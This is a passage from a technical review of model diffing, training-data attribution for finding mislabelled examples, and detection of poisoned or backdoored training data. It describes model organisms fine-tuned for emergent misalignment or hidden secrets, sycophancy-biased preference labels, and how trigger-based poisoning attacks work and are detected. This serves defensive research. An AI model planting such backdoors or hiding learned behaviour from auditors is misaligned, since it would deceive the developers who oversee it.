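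When a feature really is exclusive to one model, the other model may still represent the concept. Llama can presumably describe the Chinese Communist Party's positions, but it has no single direction that works like Qwen's.

### Narrow fine-tuning

A standard crosscoder can miss the effects of narrow fine-tuning, which trains a model on a single subject. Suppose the activations have a length of 10 and fine-tuning shifts them by 0.1. If the crosscoder's reconstruction leaves out the shift, its squared error rises by only 0.01, compared with a total squared length of 100, so its features will be used for something else.

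Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, make the shift a target in its own right. They add this term to the loss:

‖(aᶠᵗ − aᵇᵃˢᵉ) − Σᵢ fᵢ(dᵢᶠᵗ − dᵢᵇᵃˢᵉ)‖²

Here "ft" stands for the fine-tuned model, and the sum covers only the 80% of features not reserved as shared. In the example, ignoring the shift now means missing the whole target. To make differences more visible, the training data also include 200,000 prompts with responses, half of the responses generated by each model. Both models then process all of these texts.

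Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten "model organisms", which are models fine-tuned to have a known behaviour. Six had been trained on bad advice about finance, medicine or extreme sports and also gave harmful answers on other subjects, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Two had learned false facts, one played a guessing game with a secret word, and one had acquired a preference for cats from training on lists of numbers.

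For each model, the researchers examined the three features with the highest relative decoder norm. They found at least one relevant feature in each of the ten cases. A BatchTopK crosscoder with reserved shared features succeeded in six cases, and two plain BatchTopK versions succeeded in four or five (the paper's counts differ).

The steering results varied. Adding one feature made the base model agree that professional bakers preheat the oven to 450°F, one of the false facts. In the misaligned models, adding a feature caused harmful answers more reliably than subtracting it prevented them, so the feature was more useful for diagnosing the problem than for fixing it. Steering never made the guessing-game model reveal its secret word, "gold", although the word was prominent in the texts that activated the feature most. For the cat-loving model, steering had weak and inconsistent effects on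 general prompts.

Kassem and colleagues report no false positives at the level of whole models, but they define a false positive as a failure to find any relevant feature, which is a false negative. When they compared a model with an exact copy of itself, all the relative norms stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, so the method correctly found no difference. This was an easy test, because identical models have identical activations. A harder test would compare two models after harmless fine-tuning on different texts.

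The crosscoders also had an advantage that an outside auditor might not have, since their training data included the fine-tuning data where available. Kassem and colleagues report that leaving these data out didn't change the results qualitatively.

### Mixture-of-experts and dense models

A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only a few of its subnetworks, whereas a dense model uses all its parameters for every token. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (Chaudhari, Hundia and Gulati, 2026) compares two small models, one of each kind, trained on the same billion tokens of code, scientific papers and stories. Both had five layers and used the same number of parameters per token.

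Chaudhari and colleagues' crosscoder captured about 87% of the variation in the activations. It found 18,940 shared features, 3,226 specific to the dense model and 910 specific to the mixture-of-experts model. The features specific to the mixture-of-experts model were active more often than the shared features, while those specific to the dense model were active less often. The researchers conclude that the mixture-of-experts model learns fewer but more specialised features.

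The counts depend on generous thresholds. A feature qualifies as specific to the dense model if Δ is above 0.7, even though its direction in the other model can be up to 60% as long. Some of the "shared" features also point in opposite directions in the two models, so the models may use them differently.

Chaudhari and colleagues did not steer or ablate any features, or examine what the features represent. Their results suggest that the two models organise information differently, but an engineer couldn't use these results to find a fault in either model.

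### Subtracting the activations

A much simpler method is to subtract one model's activations from the other's. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, call their version the Activation Difference Lens (ADL). They run the base and fine-tuned models on 10,000 ordinary web texts and average the difference in activations at each of the first five tokens. To interpret the average, they insert it into the model to see which words it makes the model predict, and they also use it to steer the fine-tuned model.

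The difference revealed the subject of the fine-tuning even though the web texts were unrelated to it. For the cat-loving model, the predicted words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers steered a model trained on risky financial advice and asked it for a joke, it recommended high-growth stocks instead.

To measure how useful the ADL results were, the researchers had the language model GPT-5 act as an investigator and try to work out what each of 33 model organisms had learned. Some investigators received the ADL results, and others could only question the two models. Another language model graded their answers from 1 to 5. A grade of 2 generally meant that the investigator had identified the broad subject, and higher grades required specific details.

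| ADL results | Prompts allowed | Grade of at least 2 | Grade of at least 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Yes | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| No | 50 | 39% | 1% |

However, the method may work this well only on artificial cases. The researchers suspect that the signal is a form of overfitting, because every training example is about the same subject. When they mixed an equal amount of ordinary text into the training data, no investigator averaged a grade above 2. Broad fine-tuning, like that used to produce chat models, left little or no trace.

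ADL, a simpler method that needs no crosscoder, also does about as well as Delta-Crosscoder. Kassem and colleagues compared the two on four kinds of model organism. The methods scored similarly on three, and ADL did better on the fourth, the cat-loving model. The comparison favours ADL in one respect, because its investigator could question the models and Delta-Crosscoder's grader could not.

### Asking a language model to compare the outputs

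Output comparison doesn't need access to activations, so outsiders can use it on commercial models. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) gave two models the same 1,000 prompts from real users. A language model listed the differences between each pair of responses, a program grouped similar differences, and the language model summarised each group in a sentence such as "Model A uses more tables". The same approach can compare one model with several others. A baseline in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) does this by asking for properties of one model's response that none of the other models' responses have.

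Kempf and colleagues checked the summaries on 500 new prompts. A summary's frequency is the share of prompts on which the difference appears, and its accuracy is the share of those prompts on which it correctly identifies the model. For a model trained on risky financial advice, the summary about harmful advice had a frequency of 3.4%, or about 17 of the 500 prompts, and an accuracy of 100%. The method also detected that the fine-tuned model's responses were shorter, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496.

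They compared this with a method that passes both models' responses through a third model with a sparse autoencoder and counts which features are active. This method uses only the third model's internals, so it still compares the two models' outputs. The two methods had similar accuracy and frequency, but the language model's summaries were more abstract. Between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, for example, the language model identified more use of tables, while the autoencoder method picked up more vertical bars and hyphens. A direct count found tables in 0.7% of the stable version's responses and 13.9% of the preview version's.

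### What the internals add

Output comparison can only find behaviour that the prompts bring out. Kempf and colleagues demonstrated this with a model fine-tuned to assume that its user was a woman. Neither of their methods found the assumption, because it never appeared explicitly in the responses. Both instead detected side effects of the fine-tuning, such as shorter and less detailed answers. Kempf and colleagues think access to the activations could plausibly have revealed the assumption, but they did not test this.

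The ADL experiment provides the most direct evidence that internals can help, because investigators with and without ADL results studied the same models. But those without them had at most 50 prompts. If 3.4% of answers to ordinary prompts were harmful, 50 prompts would produce fewer than two harmful answers, while 1,000 would produce about 34. An investigator can choose more revealing prompts, but only after guessing what to look for. Both research groups studied risky financial advice using a version of Qwen 2.5 7B, and comparing outputs on 1,000 prompts also revealed the fault.

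The evidence from crosscoders is less direct. The copyright feature surprised the researchers, but the refusals it controls are visible in the model's responses, so comparing outputs on suitable prompts might have found them. Jiralerspong and Bricken also mention that Anthropic used model diffing to track how Claude Sonnet 4.5's ability to recognise tests developed during training. A developer therefore found the method useful on a commercial model, but comparing outputs might also have revealed the change.

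A fairer test would apply crosscoders, ADL and a large output comparison to the same models. It should include faults that rarely appear in responses, such as the hidden assumption about gender, and it should mix the fine-tuning data with ordinary text so that the answer isn't obvious from the activations.

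## Finding mislabelled training examples by their influence

Comparing two models can show what changed during training, but not which training examples caused the change. Training-data attribution aims to identify those examples, and one of its main uses is finding label noise, such as newsletters that users of a spam filter have marked as spam. A large training set has too many messages to reread, so the goal is to rank the likely errors first.

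### Estimating the effect of removing one example

*Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) avoids retraining a model for every example by adapting influence functions from statistics. Statisticians had used these functions since the 1970s, mostly on small data sets.

Let L(z, θ) be the loss on example z of a model with parameters θ. Training looks for the parameters θ̂ that minimise R(θ), the average loss over n examples. The derivation has four steps:

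1. Give one example z a little extra weight ε. The new parameters minimise R(θ) + εL(z, θ).
2. At a minimum, the gradient is zero. If Δ is the change in the parameters, then ∇R(θ̂ + Δ) + ε∇L(z, θ̂ + Δ) = 0.
3. Simplify this for a small ε. Because ∇R(θ̂) is already zero, ∇R(θ̂ + Δ) is approximately HΔ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of R. This leaves HΔ + ε∇L(z, θ̂) ≈ 0.
4. Solve for the change in the parameters:

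Δ ≈ −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

Each example has a weight of 1/n in the average, so removing z means setting ε to −1/n. The gradient measures how strongly z pulls on the parameters. The inverse Hessian converts that pull into a change in the parameters, which is smaller when moving them would sharply increase the loss on the other examples.

To find the effect on another example z′, multiply the change in the parameters by the gradient of the loss on z′. For each unit of extra weight on z, the loss on z′ changes by

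I(z, z′) = −∇L(z′, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

A positive value means that z is harmful to z′, because more weight on z raises the loss on z′. Self-influence, I(z, z), is the effect of an example on its own loss. It is normally negative, so researchers rank examples by its absolute value.

The simplest model to try this on estimates a single number θ from the values 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6. Under the squared loss (x − θ)², the best estimate is the mean, 2. The gradient for a value x is 2(θ − x), and the Hessian is 2.

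| Value | Loss | Gradient | Size of self-influence | Predicted shift in the mean after removal | True shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each 1 | 1 | 2 | 2² / 2 = 2 | +0.2 | +0.25 |
| 6 | 16 | −8 | 8² / 2 = 32 | −0.8 | −1 |

The 6 stands out. The predicted shifts are 20% too small because the formula assumes a tiny change in weight, and removing one value out of five is a large change. With 1,000 values, the prediction would be only 0.1% too small. However, a self-influence of 32 doesn't prove the 6 is a mistake, since it could be a correct measurement of something unusual.

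Self-influence is exactly twice the loss in this example, so ranking by loss would give the same order. The two rankings can differ in other models. In logistic regression with two classes, the size of the self-influence is

(1 − p)² × xᵀH⁻¹x

where p is the probability that the model gives to the example's label. The first factor increases with the loss. The second is large if the input x has unusual features, because few other examples hold the corresponding weights in place. An email full of rare words can therefore rank above an ordinary one even if the model finds both labels equally unlikely.

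### Ranking examples for human review

*Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) explains why wrong labels tend to have high self-influence. If a label is right, similar examples usually support it, so the model would predict it even without training on that example. A wrong label has less support, so the model has to change more to fit it.

Koh and Liang tested self-influence on a spam filter, a logistic regression trained on the words in 4,147 Enron emails. They flipped the labels of a random 10% of the emails before training, then ranked all the emails by self-influence. A simulated reviewer worked down the list and corrected each flipped label. Over 40 repeats with different flips, this order took fewer checks to repair the data than reviewing the emails with the highest training loss first or reviewing them in random order.

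The test favoured influence functions in several ways. The simulated reviewer never made a mistake, whereas a real one may disagree with colleagues about what counts as spam. Randomly flipped labels are also probably easier to find than real errors, which people tend to make on ambiguous messages. The model was a logistic regression, which, unlike a deep network, meets the mathematical assumptions behind the formula.

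The reviewer also can't tell from a ranking when to stop. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) points out that a common benchmark for these rankings measures how early the errors appear in the list, not whether any threshold separates them from correct labels. A team could review the list in batches and stop when a batch contains too few errors to be worth the time.

### TracIn and Data Shapley

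The Hessian is the main obstacle to using influence functions on large networks. A model with p parameters has a Hessian with p² entries, which is about 120 trillion for an image classifier with 11 million parameters. Koh and Liang avoid building the whole matrix. For a given z′, they compute H⁻¹∇L(z′, θ̂) once and reuse it for every training example. This reuse saves much less work for self-influence, because every training example is its own z′.

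TracIn avoids the Hessian by following the training run. Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020) introduced it in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*. Whenever the model trains on z, the resulting drop in the loss on z′ counts towards z's score. Recording every step would take too long, so the practical version uses checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training:

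TracIn(z, z′) = Σᵢ ηᵢ ∇L(z, θᵢ) · ∇L(z′, θᵢ)

Here θᵢ are the parameters at checkpoint i, and ηᵢ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the training steps. A positive score means that z lowered the loss on z′, so the sign is opposite to that of I(z, z′). For self-influence, the formula adds up the squared length of the example's gradient at each checkpoint.

Pruthi and colleagues tested TracIn on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training pictures. They changed 10% of the labels to the wrong class to which a model trained on correct data gave the highest probability, which should be harder to detect than a random class. TracIn placed more than 80% of the wrong labels in the top 20% of its ranking. Influence functions and another attribution method, representer points, placed less than 50% there. A reviewer who checked those top 10,000 pictures in TracIn's ranking would find over 4,000 of the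 5,000 errors, compared with about 1,000 in a random selection of the same size.

TracIn may do better because it uses earlier checkpoints. The final network fitted 99.6% of its training labels, so it must have learned at least 4,800 of the 5,000 wrong ones. Once a network has memorised a wrong label, its loss and gradient on that example can be very small. *The Mirrored Influence Hypothesis* (2024) gives small gradients as a reason influence scores can miss mislabelled pictures. The checkpoints also revealed different errors, with the 30th ranking more mislabelled deer and frogs near the top and the 150th ranking more mislabelled trucks there.

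The gap was smaller on an easier task. *f-INE* (2025) tested its method on handwritten digits with 20% of the labels randomly wrong. The method did about as well as TracIn and only 3.8% better than influence functions.

All these methods score one example at a time, which can be misleading when examples duplicate each other. *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples* (K and Søgaard, 2021) illustrates this with pairs of neighbouring points. Removing either point barely moves the boundary between two classes, but removing both changes it completely.

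Data Shapley, which Ghorbani and Zou proposed in 2019, takes such overlaps into account. It uses the same average over subsets as SHAP, but it measures how much each training example changes the model's performance, rather than how much each feature changes its output. Suppose either of two identical examples raises accuracy from 50% to 80%, and adding the other has no further effect. Removing one at a time gives both a score of 0, while Data Shapley gives each 15 percentage points. Mislabelled examples should get low or negative scores. Even approximate versions require many training runs, which usually take too much compute for a large network.

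### Whether the estimates match retraining

Influence functions are supposed to predict the effect of removing an example and retraining, but they often fail to do so in deep networks. Koh and Liang found a correlation of 0.86 between predicted and actual changes in loss, though their network had only 2,616 parameters. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, found that the estimates were fairly accurate in shallow networks and often wrong in deep, wide ones. Accuracy also depended on the choice of test example and on weight decay, which penalises large parameters. Earlier work had suggested regularisation, such as weight decay, as a remedy, but Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) report in *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* that it does not always help.

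Retraining itself is an unreliable standard, though. K and Søgaard trained small networks on 1,000 handwritten zeros and ones, changing only the random starting weights. They then compared the scores from different runs:

| Method | Correlation between runs | Overlap in the top 10% of examples |
|---|---|---|
| Removing each example and retraining | 0.04 | 19% |
| Influence functions | 0.02 | 26% |
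| TracIn with checkpoints | 0.78 | 56% |

Two unrelated rankings would overlap by 10%. If retraining gives a different answer each time, no estimate can match it consistently. K and Søgaard recommend averaging the scores over several training runs. TracIn's stability is an advantage, but a stable score can still be wrong. In K and Søgaard's study, the most stable methods were the worst at detecting poisoned data.

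*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (Bae, Ng and colleagues, 2022) addresses this mismatch. The formula assumes that training has reached a unique minimum, which is not true of most neural networks, so researchers usually add a damping term λ and use (H + λI)⁻¹ instead of H⁻¹. According to Bae and colleagues, the result approximates a different quantity, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). The PBRF describes how the trained model would change if it were adjusted to raise its loss on one example while keeping its parameters and its other outputs close to their current values. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applies the same interpretation to language models.

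The PBRF can find wrong labels even though it does not predict the result of retraining. Bae and colleagues randomly relabelled 10% of a small set of handwritten digits. When they ranked the examples by the PBRF, the top 20% contained over 80% of the mislabelled ones. Influence functions closely approximated the PBRF.

Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues (2023) examine five assumptions behind influence estimates in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*. They argue that four can be repaired or avoided. The fifth, that a small change in an example's weight has only a small effect on the final parameters, can fail because a small difference early in training alters every later step, so two runs can drift far apart. In their experiments, the distance between the two runs' parameters grew exponentially with the sum of the learning rates. TracIn has a related problem,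 because it adds up the training steps as if each one had no effect on the next.

To measure how long the predictions stay accurate, Schioppa and colleagues started from a saved model, reduced the weight of one example and continued training. They kept everything else the same, including the order of the data. For BERT, a language model being trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative, the predicted and actual changes in loss were highly correlated after a few steps, but the correlation soon fell to around zero. The correlation for an image classifier was never as high, and it also declined.

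Schioppa and colleagues conclude that influence can predict the effect of a little more training, but not of retraining from scratch, so they suggest using it for quick corrections. For each wrong prediction, they found the 50 training examples that supported it most, gave them the test example's correct label, and trained for up to 50 more steps. With BERT, this corrected far more errors than relabelling random examples. With the image classifier, the success rate rose by only 2%. Most of the original training labels were correct, so the researchers often fixed a prediction by replacing correct labels with wrong ones. Their results are evidence that influence can find examples that control a prediction, but they don't show that those examples are mislabelled.

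*How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* (2026) traces much of the error in methods like TracIn to formulas that don't match the real training procedure, for example by assuming a different optimiser. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) finds that how well influence scores detect wrong labels on CIFAR-10 depends on exactly how influence is defined. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) still says the original influence functions perform poorly in practice.

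This debate matters less for cleaning labels, because a reviewer only needs the mislabelled examples to rank high, and in several of the experiments above they did, even with inaccurate influence estimates. Accuracy matters more if an engineer wants to claim that a particular training example caused the model to make a particular error.

### Starting from a known error

Engineers can use self-influence without knowing what the model gets wrong. If they have found a test case that the model gets wrong, they can instead rank the training examples by how much each one raises the loss on that case.

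Koh and Liang demonstrated this with a model that predicted whether diabetic patients would be readmitted to hospital. They cut the training data's 24 children to four by removing 20 who had not been readmitted. Three of the remaining four had been readmitted, and the model trained on this data misclassified many children in the test set. For one of these, the four training children were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient. Inspecting the model's weights would not have revealed the problem, since 14 of the 127 features had larger weights than the feature for being a child. However, the four children's labels were correct, and the errors came from removing the other 20.

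Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, used the same approach to look for wrong labels. They first trained a small network to tell handwritten fours from nines, after relabelling 20% of the nines as fours. They scored each training image by its average influence over all misclassified test images. At one threshold, the scores flagged almost 90% of the relabelled images and only 0.4% of the others.

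Mislabelled chest X-rays were much harder to find. Jørgensen and colleagues trained a larger network to detect pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs, after changing 20% of the positive labels to negative. Images with flipped labels again tended to have higher scores, but their scores overlapped much more with those of the other images. They also show the ten most harmful training images for one misclassified test image from each data set. All ten had flipped labels in the digit example, compared with only three in the X-ray example.

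Three flipped images out of ten is weaker evidence than Jørgensen and colleagues suggest. They consider it significant because it is above the 20% rate of flipped labels, but even if that rate applied to all training images, ten random images would include at least three flipped ones about 32% of the time. The true rate was lower because only positive labels changed. If half of the images were positive, the overall rate was about 10%, and the probability falls to about 7%. The result also comes from a single test image.

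The result may be weaker because the researchers computed the Hessian only for the network's last layer. They also suggest that the network may not have learned the complex structures in X-rays. Some of the other seven images had unusual patterns or artefacts, which could have made them influential even if their labels were correct. Some may also have been mislabelled in the original data, in which case the score of three would be too low.

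Influence can also help find bad labels in human feedback. To train a chatbot, developers often ask people which of two responses is better and train a reward model to predict their choices. The reward model then guides the chatbot's training. If annotators favour long or flattering responses, the chatbot can learn to produce them.

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, tested whether influence could find biased choices among 15,000 comparisons. They flipped 6.56% of the labels to favour longer responses, or 4.17% to favour sycophantic ones. They trained a reward model based on Llama-3-8B and measured how much each comparison raised the loss on a validation set of trusted choices. This measure detected the flipped labels with an AUC of 0.80 for length bias and 0.71 for sycophancy, while other scoring methods reached about 0.6.

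The validation set largely determines what this method can find. For length bias, the validation set contained 2,629 comparisons in which the preferred response was both helpful and short. Detection was accurate with as few as 50 validation examples, but the AUC fell to 0.62 when the examples came from a different data set.

Min and colleagues also searched the original data for errors they had not planted. Human annotators judged 47 of the 100 most harmful labels to be wrong, compared with 13 of 100 random ones. Finding these errors is better evidence of practical value than finding deliberately flipped labels. But 38 of the 100 flagged labels were correct and the annotators tied on the other 15, so automatically deleting all 100 would have removed a lot of good data.

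### Showing the annotator a conflicting example

A ranking doesn't tell an annotator why a label looks suspicious. CINCER, which Teso, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Interactive Label Cleaning with Example-based Explanations*, shows each suspicious example beside a training example that conflicts with it. It works on data that arrive one example at a time:

1. Compare the probability of the model's predicted label with that of the given label. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the new example is suspicious.
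2. Among the training examples that have the predicted label, find the one that most raises the loss on the new example. This is the counter-example.
3. Show both to the annotator, who can correct either label or both.
4. Add the new example to the training set and retrain the model.

Suppose a new picture has the label "4", but the model gives "9" a probability of 0.7 and "4" a probability of 0.1. The difference of 0.6 is above the threshold of 0.2 that Teso and colleagues used, so CINCER displays an influential training picture labelled "9". If that picture is a nine, the new label is probably wrong. If it is a mislabelled four, the old label may have caused the model's error, and the annotator can correct that label.

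CINCER chooses the counter-example using the influence formula, but replaces the Hessian with the Fisher information matrix, which is built from the model's gradients. This matrix never has negative curvature, so the calculation is more stable. Teso and colleagues got the best practical results by using only the network's top layer. Showing the most similar training example instead produced less accurate models.

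In tests on five data sets in which 20% of the labels were wrong, CINCER cleaned between 33% and 80% more examples than the alternatives, one of which showed only the suspicious example. CINCER detected about 75% of the mislabelled examples, compared with 50% for the other methods. Only about 5% of its queries contained no wrong label.

Part of this advantage comes from giving the annotator more to check, because the methods made similar numbers of queries but each CINCER query contains two examples. A fairer comparison would let the other methods show a second suspicious example too. The experiments used artificially corrupted labels and did not test whether the pairs helped people make better decisions. Testing that would require experiments on how people use the examples, as it would for attribution maps of mislabelled images.

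### Cheaper detectors

Several methods look for wrong labels without identifying influential examples. The simplest is to rank the training examples by loss, which takes one pass of the model over the data. This ranking can miss a wrong label that the network has memorised, because the loss on that example may then be low.

Confident learning avoids this by judging each example with a model that has not trained on it. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang describe the method in a 2021 paper, and *An Empirical Study of Automated Mislabel Detection in Real World Vision Datasets* (2023) notes that its open-source implementation, Cleanlab, is widely used. In outline, it has three steps:

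1. Divide the data into several parts. Predict the labels in each part with a model trained on the others.
2. For each class, average the predicted probability of that class over the examples that carry its label. This average is the class's threshold.
3. Flag an example if the probability of a different class reaches that class's threshold and is higher than that of any other class that reaches its own.

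Suppose the average is 0.9 for "spam" and 0.7 for "not spam". The method flags an email labelled "spam" if the model gives "not spam" a probability of 0.8. But it doesn't flag an email labelled "not spam" if the model gives "spam" a probability of 0.8, because the model is usually more confident about spam. The thresholds therefore adjust for classes that are easier or harder for the model.

*An Empirical Study of Automated Mislabel Detection in Real World Vision Datasets* describes two other approaches. The area under the margin is the difference between the score for the given label and the highest score for any other label, averaged over training. A low value suggests a mislabelled example. SimiFeat uses a pretrained network to compare an example's label with those of similar examples, so it requires no new training run.

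These detectors don't always need much less computation than influence. Confident learning with the data split into five parts takes five training runs, while TracIn can use the checkpoints from a single run and only the last layer's gradients. Influence needs a lot of computation when it involves the Hessian or the gradients of a large model. Min and colleagues needed 11.1 hours to compute and compress the gradients for 100,000 comparisons, although the influence calculation then took only 92 seconds. An earlier method took 28.8 hours.

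There is little direct evidence that influence finds scattered labelling errors better than the simpler detectors. It beat training loss in Koh and Liang's spam experiment, but that experiment used a small linear model. The comparisons that established TracIn were against other attribution methods. For random errors in an image or text classifier, a team should therefore start with loss or confident learning and use influence only if it finds additional errors in a sample.

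The case for using influence is stronger when the errors are systematic. If annotators consistently prefer long responses, a reward model can learn this preference and have a low loss on the biased labels. In Min and colleagues' experiments, two measures of the model's uncertainty did much worse than influence. Unlike those measures, influence used a trusted validation set. But two methods that measured distance to the validation examples did no better than the uncertainty measures, so the validation set alone does not explain the gap.

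Selecting examples by influence can be worthwhile if reviewers' time is expensive. At the rates Min and colleagues found, a reviewer would need to check about 360 random comparisons to find 47 wrong labels, but only 100 selected by influence. If each check took two minutes, the selection would save almost nine hours. The saving would be smaller compared with a list ranked by loss, which Min and colleagues did not give to the annotators.

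## Finding poisoned images and misleading artefacts in training sets

Self-influence works best on scattered label errors, where few similar examples have the same wrong label. It works less well on poisoned examples because they reinforce each other. If an attacker puts the same sticker on many pictures of stop signs and labels them all "speed limit", the sticker reliably predicts the label, and the model can learn it like any real feature of a sign.

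Poisoned pictures can therefore have a very low loss. Suppose a trained model assigns a probability of 0.99 to the label of a stickered sign and 0.2 to the label of a randomly mislabelled sign. The usual loss, −ln p, is then 0.01 for the stickered sign and 1.6 for the mislabelled one. A reviewer who starts with the highest losses would reach the random error early and the poisoned picture near the end.

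Testing whether the model improves without certain examples doesn't help much either. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) point out in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* that defenders have no test pictures with the trigger, so the backdoor doesn't lower the accuracy they measure.

### Activation clustering

A poisoned network gives ordinary speed-limit signs and stickered stop signs the same label, but for different reasons. In the stickered signs, it detects the features of a stop sign together with the sticker. Chen and colleagues expected this difference to appear in the network's activations, and developed a method with four steps:

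1. Train a network on the untrusted data.
2. Run every training picture through the network and record the activations in the last hidden layer.
3. Sort the pictures by label. Within each label, compress the activations to ten numbers per picture and divide the pictures into two clusters with k-means, which assigns each picture to the nearer of two centres.
4. Decide whether either cluster is poisoned.

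Sorting by label matters because poisoned pictures can be rare in the data set but common in the class they target. If a data set has 1,000 classes of 1,000 pictures each, 250 added poisoned pictures make up 0.025% of the data but 20% of the target class.

The last step is necessary because k-means always produces two clusters, even in a clean class. The simplest test is to compare their sizes, since a clean class should split roughly in half. Another is the silhouette score, which is high when the clusters are compact and far apart. The third test, exclusionary reclassification, removes a cluster, trains a new network without it and uses that network to classify the removed pictures. The score is

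l / p

where l is the number of pictures that get their given label and p is the number that get the most common other label. If the new network calls 90 of the removed "speed limit" pictures stop signs and only one a speed limit, the score is about 0.01. Chen and colleagues suggest treating a cluster as poisoned if its score is below 1. These are some of their results:

| Class | Poisoned? | Smaller cluster | Silhouette score | Reclassification score |
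|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten fours | Yes | 15% | 0.22 | 0 |
| Handwritten fours | No | 30% | 0.09 | 15.47 |
| Warning signs | Yes | 29% | 0.09 | 0 |
| Warning signs | No | 45% | 0.09 | 5.83 |
| Negative film reviews | Yes | 9% | 0.30 | 0.01 |
| Negative film reviews | No | 44% | 0.07 | 315.5 |

Cluster size and silhouette score would both miss the poisoned warning signs, because those images split into clusters almost exactly as the clean fours did. Reclassification distinguished the poisoned and clean versions of all ten classes tested, but it requires training another network.

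Activation clustering sorted 99.97% of handwritten digits correctly when 10% of each class was poisoned, compared with 58.6% for clustering the raw pixels. It made no errors on the traffic signs or film reviews. However, these were simple data sets, and the poisoned share of a class was never below about 10%.

A person can check a suspicious cluster by looking at a grid of its images or at their average. In the film reviews, one cluster of 479 reviews labelled negative had "good" and "fun" among its main words, along with the signature used as the trigger.

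Chen and colleagues repaired the digit classifier by giving the poisoned pictures their original labels and continuing to train on them. This took 14 passes through the relabelled pictures, while retraining from scratch took 80 passes through the whole data set. On a mixture of clean and poisoned test pictures, the error rate for each digit fell from 31–35% to at most 1.6%.

### Spectral signatures

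Tran, Li and Madry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, give each picture an outlier score instead of dividing the class into clusters. For all pictures with the same label, let a(xᵢ) be the activations for picture i and â their average. The score is

τᵢ = ((a(xᵢ) − â) · v)²

where v is the top singular vector, the direction in which the activations vary most. A defender removes the pictures with the highest scores in each class and retrains the model.

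Suppose ten pictures have the label "aeroplane", and the network has two activations. The first varies only slightly. The second is 0 for nine clean pictures and 10 for a poisoned one, so v points almost entirely along the second activation. The second activation averages 1, so the clean pictures each score about (0 − 1)² = 1 and the poisoned picture scores about (10 − 1)² = 81.

The score singles out poisoned pictures only when they are a minority of the class. If five of the ten pictures were poisoned, the average would be 5 and every picture would score 25. If seven were poisoned, the clean pictures would get the higher scores, and the defender would remove them first.

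Tran and colleagues report that their method often removed all the poisoned examples. After retraining, the misclassification rate on pictures with the trigger was within 1% of the rate for a network trained on clean data. The defender still has to decide how many pictures to remove and, if the target class is unknown, has to discard some clean pictures from every other class.

### Testing the region behind a prediction

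Attribution can be followed by a causal test. SentiNet (Chou, Tramèr and Pellegrino, 2018) finds the region of a picture that drives the prediction and pastes it onto other pictures. If a sticker from one stop sign makes the model label many unrelated pictures "speed limit", it is probably a trigger. Any pasted patch can hide part of an object, so the test also needs a comparison with a meaningless patch of the same size.

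SentiNet needs no prior knowledge of the attack. Chou and colleagues report very competitive results against poisoned data, backdoored networks and adversarial patches, including patches designed to defeat SentiNet. But they assume that the attacker's pattern occupies one connected region and works on many pictures.

An attribution map can reveal a backdoor clearly when the defender already has the trigger. Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2020) measured this in *TrojanZoo*, a platform for testing backdoor attacks and defences. They took 100 pictures with and without a trigger and computed attribution maps for each version on a clean model and a backdoored one. The distance between two maps M and M* with n pixels is

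(1/n) Σᵢ |M*ᵢ − Mᵢ|

| Model | Map for the original class | Map for the attacker's target class |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.08% | 0.12% |
| Backdoored | 0.63% | 8.52% |

Adding the trigger changed the target-class map about 70 times as much in the backdoored model as in the clean one. A defender who looked only at maps for the original class would have seen a much smaller change. However, the result comes from a single pair of models, and a defender who has the trigger could instead check whether it changes the model's predictions.

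Attribution maps of clean images were much less useful. Pang and colleagues also tested NeuronInspect, which looks for unusual attribution maps without using the trigger. It gives each class an anomaly score and treats scores above 2 as suspicious. Across eight kinds of attack, the average score for the target class stayed below that threshold, ranging from 0.41 to 1.28.

Sikka, Sur and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Trojaned DNNs Using Counterfactual Attributions*, do more with clean pictures. A counterfactual attribution shows how much each neuron contributes to a class that the model did not choose. For a correctly labelled stop sign, for example, it could show which neurons contribute to "speed limit". The method has three steps:

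1. For each class, find the neurons that consistently contribute to it when the model sees clean pictures of other classes. Sikka and colleagues call these ghost neurons.
2. Gradually increase the activations of these neurons and measure the model's accuracy. In a backdoored model, accuracy should fall quickly because the neurons that respond to the trigger switch predictions to the target class. In a clean model, it should fall more slowly.
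3. Give the accuracy curves for all classes to another network, which judges whether the model has a backdoor.

The second step tests whether the neurons affect predictions, which NeuronInspect's maps can't show. Sikka and colleagues used data sets with over 1,000 models, some with triggers that resemble photo filters, and report a 10% improvement over earlier methods. They assume the trigger still works after small changes. In their analysis, this robustness concentrates the trigger's effect in a few neurons. Their method identifies a suspicious model but not the poisoned pictures, so it can't clean a training set by itself.

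### Artefacts in correctly labelled pictures

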